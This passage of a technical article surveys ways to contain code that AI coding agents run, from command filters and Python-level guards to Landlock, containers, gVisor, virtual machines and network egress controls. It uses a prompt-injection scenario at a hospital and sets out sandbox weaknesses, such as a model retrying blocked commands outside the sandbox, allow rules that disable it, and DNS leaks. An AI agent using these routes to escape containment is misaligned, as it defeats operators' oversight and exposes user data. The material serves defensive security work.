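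A second model is a useful check, and probably a better one than a tired user. But it can misjudge any particular command, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They also note that Auto-review never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. Similarly, Claude Code's reviewer does not normally receive the code of imported packages.

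### What command filters are good for

Filters work best against accidents. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably use the common form of a command, the form that rules are most likely to match. Anthropic says that Claude Code's deny and ask rules cover the form that the model usually produces and are not "a security boundary around the program". Docker likewise says that its permission rules help prevent accidental operations but should not serve as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

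Filters can also direct attention to unusual requests. OpenAI (2026) lets Codex run common harmless commands without approval, such as those that display information about a code change, and blocks specific dangerous commands or sends them for review. The allow rules also let the permitted commands run outside the sandbox. In one of the agents that Li tested, a matching allow rule switched off the sandbox even though the user had set the sandbox to read-only. Defenders should therefore check what an allow rule changes in their product besides the need for approval.

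With a well-configured sandbox, NVIDIA considers command rules redundant, though they may still help if someone has configured the sandbox wrongly.

The harness can also record every request and decision. When OpenAI's security software reports unusual activity by Codex, an AI system examines these records and passes its analysis to the security staff. OpenAI also uses the records to see how often the network controls block or flag a connection and which settings need adjusting.

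At the hospital, a filter could send every package installation to the analyst, refuse the usual commands for deleting files, and save a copy of each script before it runs. If patient data later turned up on an unknown server, staff could see which script had run and who had approved it. But they would need records from the kernel, the database or the proxy to find out which files the script opened and which addresses it contacted.

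## Restricting Python from inside the interpreter

A command filter acts before a program starts, while a restriction inside the interpreter can act later, when the script tries to import a module or open a file. A developer can add such a restriction without a container, a second machine or administrator rights. But the process itself is not sandboxed, so if the restriction fails, the script has all the rights of its user account.

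### What each method checks

CPython, the standard implementation of Python, parses a script into a syntax tree of its statements and expressions. It then compiles the tree into simple instructions called bytecode and executes them. During execution, it looks up built-in functions such as open() by name and loads modules when the script imports them. Developers have placed checks at each of these points and often combine several. In the table, "host program" means the trusted program that runs the script, such as an agent's harness.

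| Method | What it checks | When | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked imports | The name of each module the script requests | At each import | A replacement import function |
| Reduced built-ins | Whether a built-in function is on a shortened list | When the script uses the function's name | The table of names that the host program gives the script |
| Checks on the parsed program | Statements, expressions and names in the syntax tree | Before the script runs | A modified compiler |
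| Custom evaluator | Each operation in the script | As the operation comes up | A separate evaluator that runs the script in place of CPython |
| Audit hooks | Operations that Python reports as events, such as opening a file | Usually just before the operation | A function that the runtime calls with the event's details |

### rexec and Bastion

Python once included a framework for running untrusted code. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes a trusted supervisor that creates a "padded cell" and runs the code inside it. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the framework for applets, small programs that arrived with a web page. Like an agent's harness, Grail had to run code that nobody had reviewed.

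The rexec module ran code in a restricted environment, and Bastion restricted access to individual objects. According to Python's *rexec* documentation, the module replaced the normal functions for opening files and importing modules with its own versions. By default, a script could import 18 built-in modules and use 15 names from os, most of them for looking up information. It could read files but not write them. Nothing limited how much memory or processor time it used.

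CPython recognised restricted code by the table of built-in functions attached to it, and denied such code certain attributes that expose the interpreter's internals. This worked only while the list of dangerous attributes was complete. Python 2.2 merged two kinds of type, which gave programs new ways to inspect objects. According to a message van Rossum quoted in *new features for 2.3?*, the failure to restrict them caused most of rexec's vulnerabilities.

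Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled the rexec and Bastion modules. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003), he wrote that the developers lacked the resources to fix them, and urged anyone using them on anonymously submitted code to stop immediately. Python 3 removed rexec. The old documentation warns of "not readily fixable security holes" but still states that untrusted code cannot break out of the restricted environment.

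### pysandbox

In 2010 a developer called Tav published a new sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they soon did. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. The first vulnerability was found three months later, and others followed. In 2013 a security challenge exposed two more in less than a day.

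Stinner gave up the pysandbox project after three years and explained why in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013). Pysandbox blocked the usual ways of opening a file, but unrelated functions could still give indirect access to the file system. Its security also depended on the whole core of Python, including more than 126,000 lines of C code in two directories, and a single bug anywhere in that core could be enough for an escape.

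The repairs had made pysandbox almost unusable. It blocked basic operations, such as deleting a dictionary entry in the normal way, and developers could not turn off any one protection without making the sandbox insecure. Stinner judged it impractical for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)".

Stinner concluded that developers should put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Stinner archived the *pysandbox* code in 2019, and its page now carries the advice to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

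### One process, one memory

These projects failed for reasons that apply to any guard inside CPython. Such a guard has trouble meeting any of the three requirements for a reference monitor: that it be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse.

A guard inside the interpreter keeps its functions and tables in the same memory as the script's data. Neither the processor nor the kernel separates them, so the guard depends on Python's rules, which let programs inspect their own objects as they run. Debuggers and testing tools need this ability. Because objects refer to one another, code that starts from a harmless value can sometimes reach a part of the interpreter that the guard was supposed to hide. The guard's author can close the known routes, but a later version of Python may add others. Code that can use ctypes can change the guard's memory directly.

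It is also hard to ensure that the guard checks every sensitive operation. Dower (2018) explains in *PEP 578*, a Python design document, that a sandbox has to withhold functions that Python itself needs. For example, if a developer completely removes the ability to compile text into bytecode, Python can no longer import modules from source code, but partial removal leaves too many indirect ways to use it. Dower writes that every past attempt to sandbox CPython had failed.

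Even a short list of permitted features depends on a lot of code. Stinner pointed out in a 2016 message, quoted in *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016), that a sandbox offering only Python's text strings already exposes about 20,000 lines of C.

The Linux kernel's developers designed it to keep different users' programs apart, but CPython has no comparable boundary between two pieces of Python code in one process. Size alone does not determine how well a program can isolate untrusted code, since the kernel is far larger than CPython and also has flaws.

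If the harness runs the agent's script in its own process, the two share memory. A failure of the interpreter-level restrictions can then expose files, network access, and anything the harness holds in memory, such as the key it uses to contact the model's provider.

### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython, a package that began as part of the web application server Zope, has lasted much longer than pysandbox. It lets a website's users add short Python scripts through the browser. Its compiler first checks the syntax tree and rejects language features outside a permitted subset. The host program then supplies a reduced set of built-in functions, along with guard functions that check at run time whether the script may perform operations such as reading a particular attribute or importing a module. The RestrictedPython documentation states that the compiler is not a sufficient sandbox on its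 own, because calls to libraries would still work.

RestrictedPython's maintainers describe the package as a tool for defining a trusted environment in which untrusted code can run, and say it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". The developer of the host program is therefore responsible for the policy, and the maintainers advise taking other measures to protect the server.

RestrictedPython needs constant upkeep. According to its change log, the maintainers permitted a new form of error handling from Python 3.11 in a 2022 release, then prohibited it in January 2025 because of a possible escape. They permitted Python's three-dot placeholder in May 2019, withdrew it that September because its security implications were unclear, and permitted it again in May 2026. In June 2026 they closed another escape. Their first release to accept Python 3.15 carried a warning that nobody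 had yet audited it for security. An operator who relies on RestrictedPython therefore has to wait for a review of each new Python version or accept an unknown risk.

### Audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has let developers register audit hooks, which are functions that the runtime calls before certain operations. These include importing a module, compiling code, opening a file, connecting to an address and loading a compiled library through ctypes. The hook receives an event name and details such as a file's path. It can then log the event, stop the operation by raising an error, or end the process.

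Dower proposed the hooks mainly for monitoring, because they can add context that the operating system's logs lack, such as which steps in a program led it to open a network port. Python has no function for removing a hook, and a company can build hooks into its own version of Python so they are active before any script starts.

A hook can stop an operation, but Dower states that the proposal is not a sandbox. Some developers used it as one anyway. Vstinner (2021) described a hacking competition built on audit hooks, after which Python's security team received several reports of supposed vulnerabilities. In November 2022, the change *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* added a warning to the documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Security-sensitive hooks must at least be added from C code before the runtime starts,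 and modules that allow arbitrary changes to memory need to be removed or closely monitored.

Even when nobody tampers with them, hooks receive only the events that Python's developers or a package's authors chose to report. Compiled code in a package can make a system call without reporting anything to Python, so a policy based on hooks can miss actions, just as a denylist of commands can.

Dower argues that detecting an intruder matters more than stopping one early, because early prevention drives attackers to methods that are harder to notice. That reasoning suits a company with staff watching its servers, but it suits the hospital less well because a script could send out patient records within seconds, and logging the transfer would not recover them. The hospital could still use hooks to learn which files and addresses its ordinary billing script uses, then base an outside sandbox's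 rules on the results.

### The local executor in smolagents

Some agent frameworks have returned to restricting the language. In smolagents, an open-source library from Hugging Face, the model can write each action as Python code, which the library runs on the user's own machine by default. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial from early 2025, explains that a custom evaluator parses the code into a syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time, instead of passing the code directly to CPython. The evaluator refuses imports that the user has not authorised, raises an error for any operation its developers have not defined, and caps the total number of operations to stop endless loops. In 2025 Hugging Face added a check on the values that operations return, to block dangerous functions and modules that the code obtains indirectly.

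Hugging Face's tutorial says that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and gives the example of a script that uses an authorised image package to fill the hard drive with pictures. The reference for version 1.26.0, *Python code executors*, says the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote one.

Public vulnerability records support this caution. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an escape from the local executor that let attackers run arbitrary code on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another weakness and links it to an incomplete fix for an earlier one.

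An attacker can use prompt injection without tampering with the model. The 2025 tutorial leaves this out when it describes attacks as unlikely with well-known models, on the grounds that someone would first have to tamper with the model.

An agent that analyses data will soon need packages that are not on the import list. Users can extend the list, but the security company NCC Group advises against adding them. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends restricting agent code to tasks such as logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and leaving databases and internet access to purpose-built tools with their own limits.

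Hugging Face's *smolagents* page lists four options for isolation: the sandbox services Modal, Blaxel and E2B, and Docker, which runs the code in a container that can be on the user's own computer. All four put the whole interpreter behind an outside boundary, as Stinner had recommended. Results returned from the sandbox can still be unsafe, because loading data in Python's pickle format can execute code. By default, smolagents therefore accepts results only in JSON, a plain data format. The examples in the 2025 tutorial copy a secret, the user's Hugging Face access token, into the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it.

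The local executor is still useful against mistakes. Hugging Face reported in the tutorial that it had used the executor for varied tasks without seeing any damage. Hermetic is another guard that runs inside the Python process. Its *Threat Model* says it is not a security boundary but recommends it for catching code that misbehaves without malice, such as a library that unexpectedly downloads a file.

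### A smaller language

Monty, an interpreter released in 2026 by the software company Pydantic, does not use CPython and so avoids several of its problems. Pydantic wrote Monty from scratch in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A script in Monty initially has no access to files, the network or environment variables, and it can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program provides.

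According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, when a script needs a file, the Monty interpreter pauses and returns a description of the operation instead of opening the file itself, and the host program controls what happens next. Scripts also cannot call compiled code, so Monty has no equivalent of ctypes. Monty's developers had no need to build routes to files, whereas a guard in CPython has to find and block every existing one.

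The interpreter can still have bugs. Pydantic offered a public bounty for breaking out of Monty, which led to the discovery of a vulnerability that the company patched. Monty originally ran inside the host program's process, where "a sandbox escape is a host compromise", as a sponsor of the second bounty wrote on Pydantic's site. By version 1.7.0, released in November 2026, Monty always ran scripts in separate worker processes. Pydantic (2026) explains that hostile input can always crash an interpreter through memory errors, and that separate processes protect the host program from these crashes. Stinner had started to move pysandbox into a separate process in 2013, largely for the same reason. Code that escaped from the interpreter could still use the user account's rights unless the operating system limited the worker process.

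Scripts lose much of Python in exchange for these limits. When Pydantic announced Monty, it lacked classes and most of the standard library, and the company said it would probably never support third-party packages. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a May 2026 release. Claude Code found Monty useful mainly for transforming data and calling a chosen set of trusted tools, and reported that unsupported features generally produced an orderly error. Developers can also connect full CPython through the same interface, but according to Pydantic's *pool architecture*, Monty's guarantees then no longer apply and a container or virtual machine has to provide the isolation.

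Such a language might suit the hospital's monthly comparison. Staff could write one function that returns the spreadsheet's rows and another that returns the month's billing records. The agent's script would compare the two and list the differences. The database password would stay in the host program, and staff, rather than the agent, would choose the spreadsheet package.

How well this limits the script depends on those two functions, because Monty runs them with the host program's full authority. If the second function accepted any database query, a script could use it to read every patient file that the password gives access to. If the analyst later asked for a statistical model of the laboratory's prices, the script could not import a library to fit one, so someone would have to write another function first. People let the agent run Python mainly to avoid that work.

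## Isolating the running process

If an agent needs all of CPython and its packages, its code has to be restricted from outside the interpreter, and the nearest place to do that is the kernel. The kernel checks a request to open a file the same way whether it comes from the os module, a program started by the agent's script, or native code the script called through ctypes.

### A permitted file and a refused one

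Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself before it runs untrusted code. For example, the hospital's harness could use it to confine the billing script to the folder with the laboratory's spreadsheet, plus the system folders that hold Python and its packages.

When the script opens the spreadsheet, Python passes the file's path to the kernel in a system call. The kernel finds the file and checks that the analyst's account may read it. It then looks for a Landlock rule that covers the file or a folder above it. The rule for the job's folder covers the spreadsheet, so the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses to read the contents.

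Suppose that hidden instructions in the spreadsheet lead the agent to write a script that opens an old export of patient records. The analyst's account also has permission to read that file, so the ordinary check succeeds. But no Landlock rule covers the file, so the kernel returns an error code instead of opening it, and Python raises a PermissionError. If the script starts a file converter to open the export instead, the converter is subject to the same rules and gets the same error.

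*Landlock*, the Linux kernel's guide to the feature of the same name (Salaün, 2026), describes each set of rules that a process applies to itself as a layer. A layer allows access when at least one of its rules does. The kernel opens a file only when the ordinary permission check and every layer allow it, so adding a layer can never give a process more access. A process cannot remove a layer, and every process it starts afterwards inherits all of its layers.

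A sandbox's file rules apply only to the script's process tree. If the script can send requests to an unrestricted program outside that tree, such as Docker's background service, that program may open a blocked file on the script's behalf. A sandbox therefore has to limit the local channels the script can use to reach other programs, as well as its access to files.

### Limits within one kernel

The simplest boundary is a second user account. An agent with its own account cannot open the analyst's private files or stop the analyst's programs. It can still read files that are open to every account, use the network, and try to exploit flaws in the kernel. This separation adds almost no runtime overhead because the kernel already checks the account on every request. But an administrator has to create the account and give it access to the files it needs, and tools that rely on the analyst's settings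 or saved logins stop working.

Linux namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in a new mount namespace sees only the folders that the sandbox's creator put there, so it finds no file at the patient export's path. Other kinds of namespace hide the machine's other processes or its network connections.

Bubblewrap is a command-line tool that builds a sandbox from namespaces. It can give the sandbox a network namespace containing only a loopback device, which connects the sandbox to itself. It also disables setuid programs, which would otherwise run with another account's rights, often the administrator's. But according to its README, bubblewrap is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox". The protection depends entirely on the caller's arguments, so two products that use bubblewrap can expose very different parts of the machine.

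Some systems restrict user namespaces. An ordinary process can create one and gain administrator-like powers inside it, which, as Salaün points out, exposes more of the kernel to attack. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default policy stops bubblewrap from creating user namespaces until an administrator adds an exception.

Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It can block calls that a data script never needs, such as those that load code into the kernel. It cannot restrict a script to particular files, because the system call contains only the memory address of the path, and a seccomp filter cannot read what is stored at that address. Debuggers and other tools fail if the filter blocks calls they need.

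Landlock restricts access to files, so it works well alongside seccomp. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) tested the pair for websites that let researchers run scientific software. The sandboxed program could not list folders that the rules did not allow, and every attempt to get around the rules with sudo, the usual command for gaining administrator rights, failed. At the time, Landlock did not cover UDP, a network protocol that name lookups often use, so blocking it required seccomp or another control. Landlock has since gained rules for UDP, but its network rules can only restrict which ports a program uses, not which computers it connects to.

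Because of these additions, a policy written for a recent kernel may contain limits that an older one does not support. Salaün recommends applying whatever limits the kernel offers, and the sample code continues without restrictions if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a trusted program that uses Landlock as extra protection against its own bugs, but an agent's harness should probably refuse to run the code instead.

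These limits add little overhead. *Sandlock*, which relies on Landlock and seccomp, took about 5 milliseconds longer to start a program than Linux without a sandbox. Any difference in the speed of the Redis database was within the noise of the test. The build tools tested, including Python and pytest, worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts a process and its children to the operations a profile permits. Under Claude Code's configuration, commands cannot open applications through Apple's automation system, and some tools written in Go fail to verify secure connections. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described the overhead of its macOS and Linux sandboxes as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower, but gave no figures.

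### Containers

A container runs a program with its own file system, which comes from a prepared image. Namespaces separate the program from the rest of the machine, and a kernel feature called cgroups can cap its memory and processor time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Docker containers as the most common sandbox for agents' code. The harness starts a new container, runs the code in it and then destroys the container.

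The script can access the image's files and any host folders that the operator mounts. If the hospital mounted the analyst's whole home folder, the container would protect very little of value. Containers can also reach the internet unless the operator blocks it.

Containers use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, each one needed about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and 512 running at once used 5% of a large server's memory. Containers do slow some work, and in *Sandlock*'s tests, Redis in Docker handled about 76% as many requests per second as it did without a container. Software that builds its own sandbox can also fail inside a container. Bubblewrap, for example, needs a weaker configuration in an ordinary container.

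The main weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running agents safely on clusters of machines, Podala Narasimha (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability can be enough for code to escape its container.

Programs that share a kernel can slow one another down even without an attack, because they compete for locks inside it. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) examined this effect by running one program for 80 minutes and, after the first ten, adding a memory-intensive neighbour every ten minutes. The program's performance fell in a container but not in a lightweight virtual machine.

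### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host but does the work of a kernel for the code in the sandbox. When a script makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts and handles it, and asks the host's kernel for help through a limited set of calls. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. Code that exploits a flaw in the Sentry still has to get past the limits on the Sentry's own process.

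gVisor's *Security Model* states that a script in gVisor can still open network connections and read and write the files that the operator makes available. gVisor also does not remove all contention on the host, because the Sentry still depends on the host's kernel for memory. Programs in gVisor also slowed down in the experiment with memory-intensive neighbours.

The second kernel also reduces compatibility with existing software and slows system calls, according to gVisor's developers. In measurements from the Chinese financial technology company Ant, interception took about 800 nanoseconds per call, compared with about 70 for a native call (gVisor, 2021). At that rate, 10,000 calls would add roughly 8 milliseconds. gVisor has changed its interception method since then, so current figures may differ.

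According to gVisor's production guide, databases and network-heavy services are likely to run slower under gVisor, but work that mainly uses the processor should slow down little or not at all. The hospital's script reads a few files and then compares rows in memory, so gVisor probably wouldn't slow it much.

### Virtual machines

A program called a hypervisor runs each virtual machine and simulates its hardware. Code that takes control of the virtual machine's kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware to reach the host.

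Conventional virtual machines simulate many devices that a short script never uses. Amazon built Firecracker to run customers' small programs on its Lambda service. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), Firecracker keeps network and storage devices but omits others, including USB and graphics processors. It therefore starts faster and gives an attacker less to attack, but an agent that trains models on a graphics processor needs a different sandbox.

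Kata Containers runs each sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel, while letting operators keep their usual container tools. It can use Firecracker or several other hypervisors. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compared Kata with two other container systems on a web server, and Kata had the lowest throughput for almost every file size.

Sandboxes with separate kernels can still share other resources. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examined information leaks through files that the host keeps in memory. Kata sandboxes created from the same image can share the host's cached copies of unchanged files, depending on how the operator supplies storage. Defenders who run code for hostile customers on the same host need to check the storage as well as the kernel. A virtual machine also does not protect a folder or password that the operator places inside it from code running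 there.

Even so, a separate kernel is the better choice when tenants may be hostile. *Sandlock* describes a tool that shares the host's kernel, but recommends lightweight virtual machines for such work.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly code runs inside a browser or other host program. *WADE* (2026), which presents a monitor for WebAssembly applications, explains that this code has no automatic access to its surroundings. It can use a file or connection only through functions that the host program supplies.

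Python can run this way because developers have compiled CPython to WebAssembly. Unlike the guards inside CPython that kept failing, this sandbox encloses the whole interpreter, including its C code, so a script that corrupts the interpreter's memory still cannot reach the host's. It can, however, read or alter anything else in the sandbox. *WADE* notes that WebAssembly programs written in languages such as C keep their memory errors and lack some of the defences that native programs have.

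NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes using Pyodide, a WebAssembly version of CPython, to run a model's charting code in the user's browser instead of on the company's server. Malicious code then cannot directly reach the server's files or other users' sessions, but it can still misuse data that the web page gives it.

Pyodide's limits matter more for larger jobs. *Pluot* (2026) reports its developers' estimate that code runs three to five times slower than in native Python. The browser must also download 6.4 MB before fetching any additional packages. Many packages with compiled code work, but others have no suitable version, and a script that imports one of those stops with an error. The hospital's script could not open its usual database connection, so the host program would have to supply the billing records.

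### Start-up time

An agent may run dozens of short commands while a person waits, so people may avoid sandboxes that start slowly. *SpecBox* (2026) reports that preparing a sandbox for each tool call can add seconds of delay, and proposes starting the sandbox the agent will most likely need while the model is still writing its request.

Much of that delay comes from loading packages and has little to do with the security boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured Python data work in gVisor. When the machine had no copy of the required image, a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15.0 of them spent downloading and unpacking one layer of packages. With the packages already on disk, importing a single large one took between 1.0 and 7.3 seconds.

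Readie shortens this with snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory after it has imported common packages. Sivaraman and colleagues model the start-up time as

*T* = *t* + *αM* + *R*

where *t* is the fixed time to create the sandbox, *M* is the snapshot's size, *α* is the time to restore each megabyte, and *R* is the time to import any packages that the snapshot lacks. In their tests, *t* was 0.32 seconds and *α* was 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A 32 MB snapshot with four common data packages would therefore be ready in about 0.42 seconds if the script needed nothing else.

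A larger snapshot leaves fewer packages to import but takes longer to restore, so Readie keeps a set of small ones and picks the best match for each script. Across 1,535 test scripts, start-up averaged about 17 seconds when each sandbox installed its packages, 5 seconds with one large shared image, and 0.8 seconds with Readie's 33 snapshots. Readie's average rose to 1.9 seconds on scripts unlike those the researchers had planned for.

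The table gives approximate times for the boundary itself. *Sandlock* describes tests of only its own tool and Docker, so its other figures are best read as rough guides.

| Boundary | Approximate start-up time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock with seccomp | 6 ms | *Sandlock* |
| Bubblewrap or the similar tool Firejail | 30 ms | *Sandlock* |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | *Sandlock* |
| Firecracker, in the hosted service E2B | Under 200 ms | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
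| gVisor | 200 ms | *Sandlock* |
| gVisor, restoring a snapshot | 320 ms plus 3.1 ms per MB | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | *Sandlock* |

For a script that imports pandas, the time difference between gVisor and Firecracker is small compared with the time pandas takes to load. Before choosing a weaker boundary for speed, operators should check whether preparing the packages in advance could save more time.

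Keeping a sandbox running between commands saves time and lets the agent reuse variables from earlier commands. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry malicious files or data from one user to the next.

### Claude Code's sandbox

The widely used Claude Code combines several of these mechanisms. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to restrict the agent's shell commands and every process they start, so the limits cover a Python script no matter what it imports or runs.

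According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any directories the user adds. Even in those directories, it blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code.

The sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that contain passwords and keys. Users can name files and environment variables to hide, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials. At the hospital, the script could read the analyst's old patient exports, though it could not alter them.

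The current defaults therefore rely on network limits to keep secrets on the machine. A command can read a user's SSH keys, for example, and only those limits prevent it from sending them elsewhere. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it promised in *Beyond permission prompts* that a compromised Claude Code could not steal those keys. Its newer documentation is more careful and says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

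Anthropic also reported in the 2025 announcement that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It did not state how many people or sessions the figure covers, and the figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented. Fewer prompts may still help users pay attention to those that remain.

Several defaults let commands run outside the sandbox or read more than they need. The table shows settings that change them.

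| Setting | Default behaviour | Stricter value and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox.enabled` | Commands run without a sandbox | `true` turns the sandbox on |
| `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` | If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it | `true` makes Claude Code exit instead |
| `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` | The model may retry a failed command outside the sandbox | `false` makes Claude Code ignore such retries |
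| `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Commands can read most of the computer | `true` blocks the home directory and other user files outside the working directories, with some exceptions |

The sandbox can fail to start, for example when the bubblewrap package is missing. On Windows, it runs only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. A company could therefore turn the sandbox on for every employee and still have some agents running without it.

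Retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox usually requires approval, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Many users have such a rule for Python or another interpreter. On their machines, the model may be able to rerun a blocked script with the user's full access and no prompt.

The `sandbox.excludedCommands` setting lists commands that always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches these commands by their text, so the setting has the same weakness as command filters. Anthropic warns that if a pattern covers an interpreter, or a script in the working directory, the model can write the code and run it outside the sandbox.

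Administrators can set all of this centrally, and turning off retries that way also stops a project's own files from loosening the sandbox. Individual users can still widen read access, according to a University of Vermont guide, because Claude Code merges their lists of readable paths with the administrator's. Anthropic offers a setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, to prevent this.

Most database drivers open their own connections instead of using the sandbox's proxy, so the billing script could not reach the database even if the hospital had allowed its address. Anthropic suggests excluding the script from the sandbox and asking the user to approve each run. The script would then run with all the analyst's rights, and if it were in the working directory, the agent could edit it between runs. It would be safer to have a program that staff maintain export the month's billing records to a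 file. The sandboxed script could then read the file without needing the database connection or the password.

### Where to put the agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates the agent's shell commands but not the agent itself. The agent's file and web tools follow permission rules in the harness. Local add-on tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, have the user's full access. For these reasons, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the built-in sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work and recommends running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine, or a separate Anthropic tool that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire process.

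Putting the agent and the code it runs in one sandbox is easier to reason about, but it leaves the agent's credentials in the same environment as that code. The agent may also need write access to its configuration files. Anthropic warns that a session could leave hooks or permission rules in them, which would take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. An operator can block writes to these files or discard the machine after each session.

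The agent can instead run outside the sandbox and send its commands into it. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes of this arrangement for Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent Pi. One runs a small version of Linux on a computer emulated in WebAssembly, another uses Apple's container system, and the third uses a conventional virtual machine. The sandbox can run on the same laptop as the agent, but commands inside it can access only the folders that the user mounts and have no network access by default.

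Willison also tried running the agent inside the sandbox but decided against it, because an agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings. Keeping the agent outside also makes the boundary easier to audit. This setup protects the laptop only if every tool does its work in the sandbox. In the demonstration with Pi, the user therefore turns off the agent's built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on the laptop.

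Podala Narasimha applies the same separation to Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The agent runs in one set of containers and its generated code in another. The code's sandbox has no cluster credentials, cannot change its own system files, and usually has no internet access. The RuntimeClass setting lets the operator choose gVisor or Kata instead of an ordinary container. The open-source Agent Sandbox project creates these sandboxes on request and can keep some ready in advance.

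As of late 2026, the effort needed to isolate the process depends on the cloud provider. Google offers a managed service built on Agent Sandbox and gVisor, and Microsoft offers managed Kata sandboxes. Amazon's Kubernetes service has no managed equivalent, so customers have to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or speed, and acknowledges that code could still escape through a flaw in gVisor or Kata.

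In the strongest version of this arrangement, the hospital would run each month's script in a new virtual machine holding only the spreadsheet, the exported billing records and the packages the script needs. The analyst's old patient exports would not be on that machine, so the hospital would not need a rule to stop the script from reading them.

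## Controlling outbound network traffic

The hospital's script may need to contact other computers even from inside a new virtual machine, for instance to download the package that reads the laboratory's spreadsheet. A request goes through several steps before any data leaves, and each step exposes different information to an egress control outside the sandbox.

### The path of one request

When an installer in the sandbox fetches a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, it first sends the registry's name to a DNS server to get a numeric IP address. A control at this step can block lookups of particular names, but it does not stop a program that already has the address. A sandbox that can look up any name can also leak small amounts of data in those names, even if it cannot connect to anything else, because a DNS server that lacks the answer forwards the query to a server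 that the domain's owner chose.

The installer then uses the kernel to connect to the address on a particular port, a number that identifies a service. Encrypted websites normally use port 443. A firewall can block the connection based on the address, the port and often the user account that opened it. It cannot reliably identify which website the installer is trying to reach, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses.

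Next, the installer and the server set up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. The installer's first message usually includes the site's name unencrypted, so that the server can present the right certificate, a signed document that proves the site's identity. A control on the route can read the name and cut the connection. But the program in the sandbox supplies that name and could send a different one.

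The installer then sends the request itself, which contains a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send something, along with a path and any accompanying data. TLS encrypts the whole request, so a control has to decrypt the connection to read any of it.

A program that uses a web proxy sends the site's name to the proxy, which looks up the address and connects, so the sandbox needs no DNS access. For an encrypted site, the program requests a tunnel to a named site and port, then sets up TLS through it, so the proxy can read the site's name but not the content.

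### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is to give the sandbox no network access. According to OpenAI, Codex's local sandbox blocks network access by default, and the agent must ask for approval to run a command that needs it. The agent can still search the web through a separate tool, which by default returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. In the cloud version, a setup phase uses the network to install packages, and the agent then works offline unless the user turns access on.

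A firewall that filters by address suits a fixed destination, such as the hospital's database server. It can permit a single address and port, whatever the protocol, so it also works for the direct connections that database drivers make. It works less well for public websites, whose addresses change. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex with a firewall built from a list of permitted domains, but calls that firewall a starting point. Anyone who relies on it has to update the permitted addresses when those domains move to new ones.

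A proxy with a list of permitted hostnames avoids that problem because it works with names directly. A decrypting proxy also ends the program's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the site.

| Control | What it can base a decision on | What it cannot determine | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing to decide | Nothing to determine | Jobs whose data and packages are already in the sandbox |
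| Firewall by address | Address, port, protocol, often the user account | Which of several sites at one address the program wants | Internal servers with fixed addresses; closing every route except the proxy |
| Proxy with permitted hostnames | The name and port the program asks for | The path, the method and the data, if the connection is encrypted | A short list of trusted sites |
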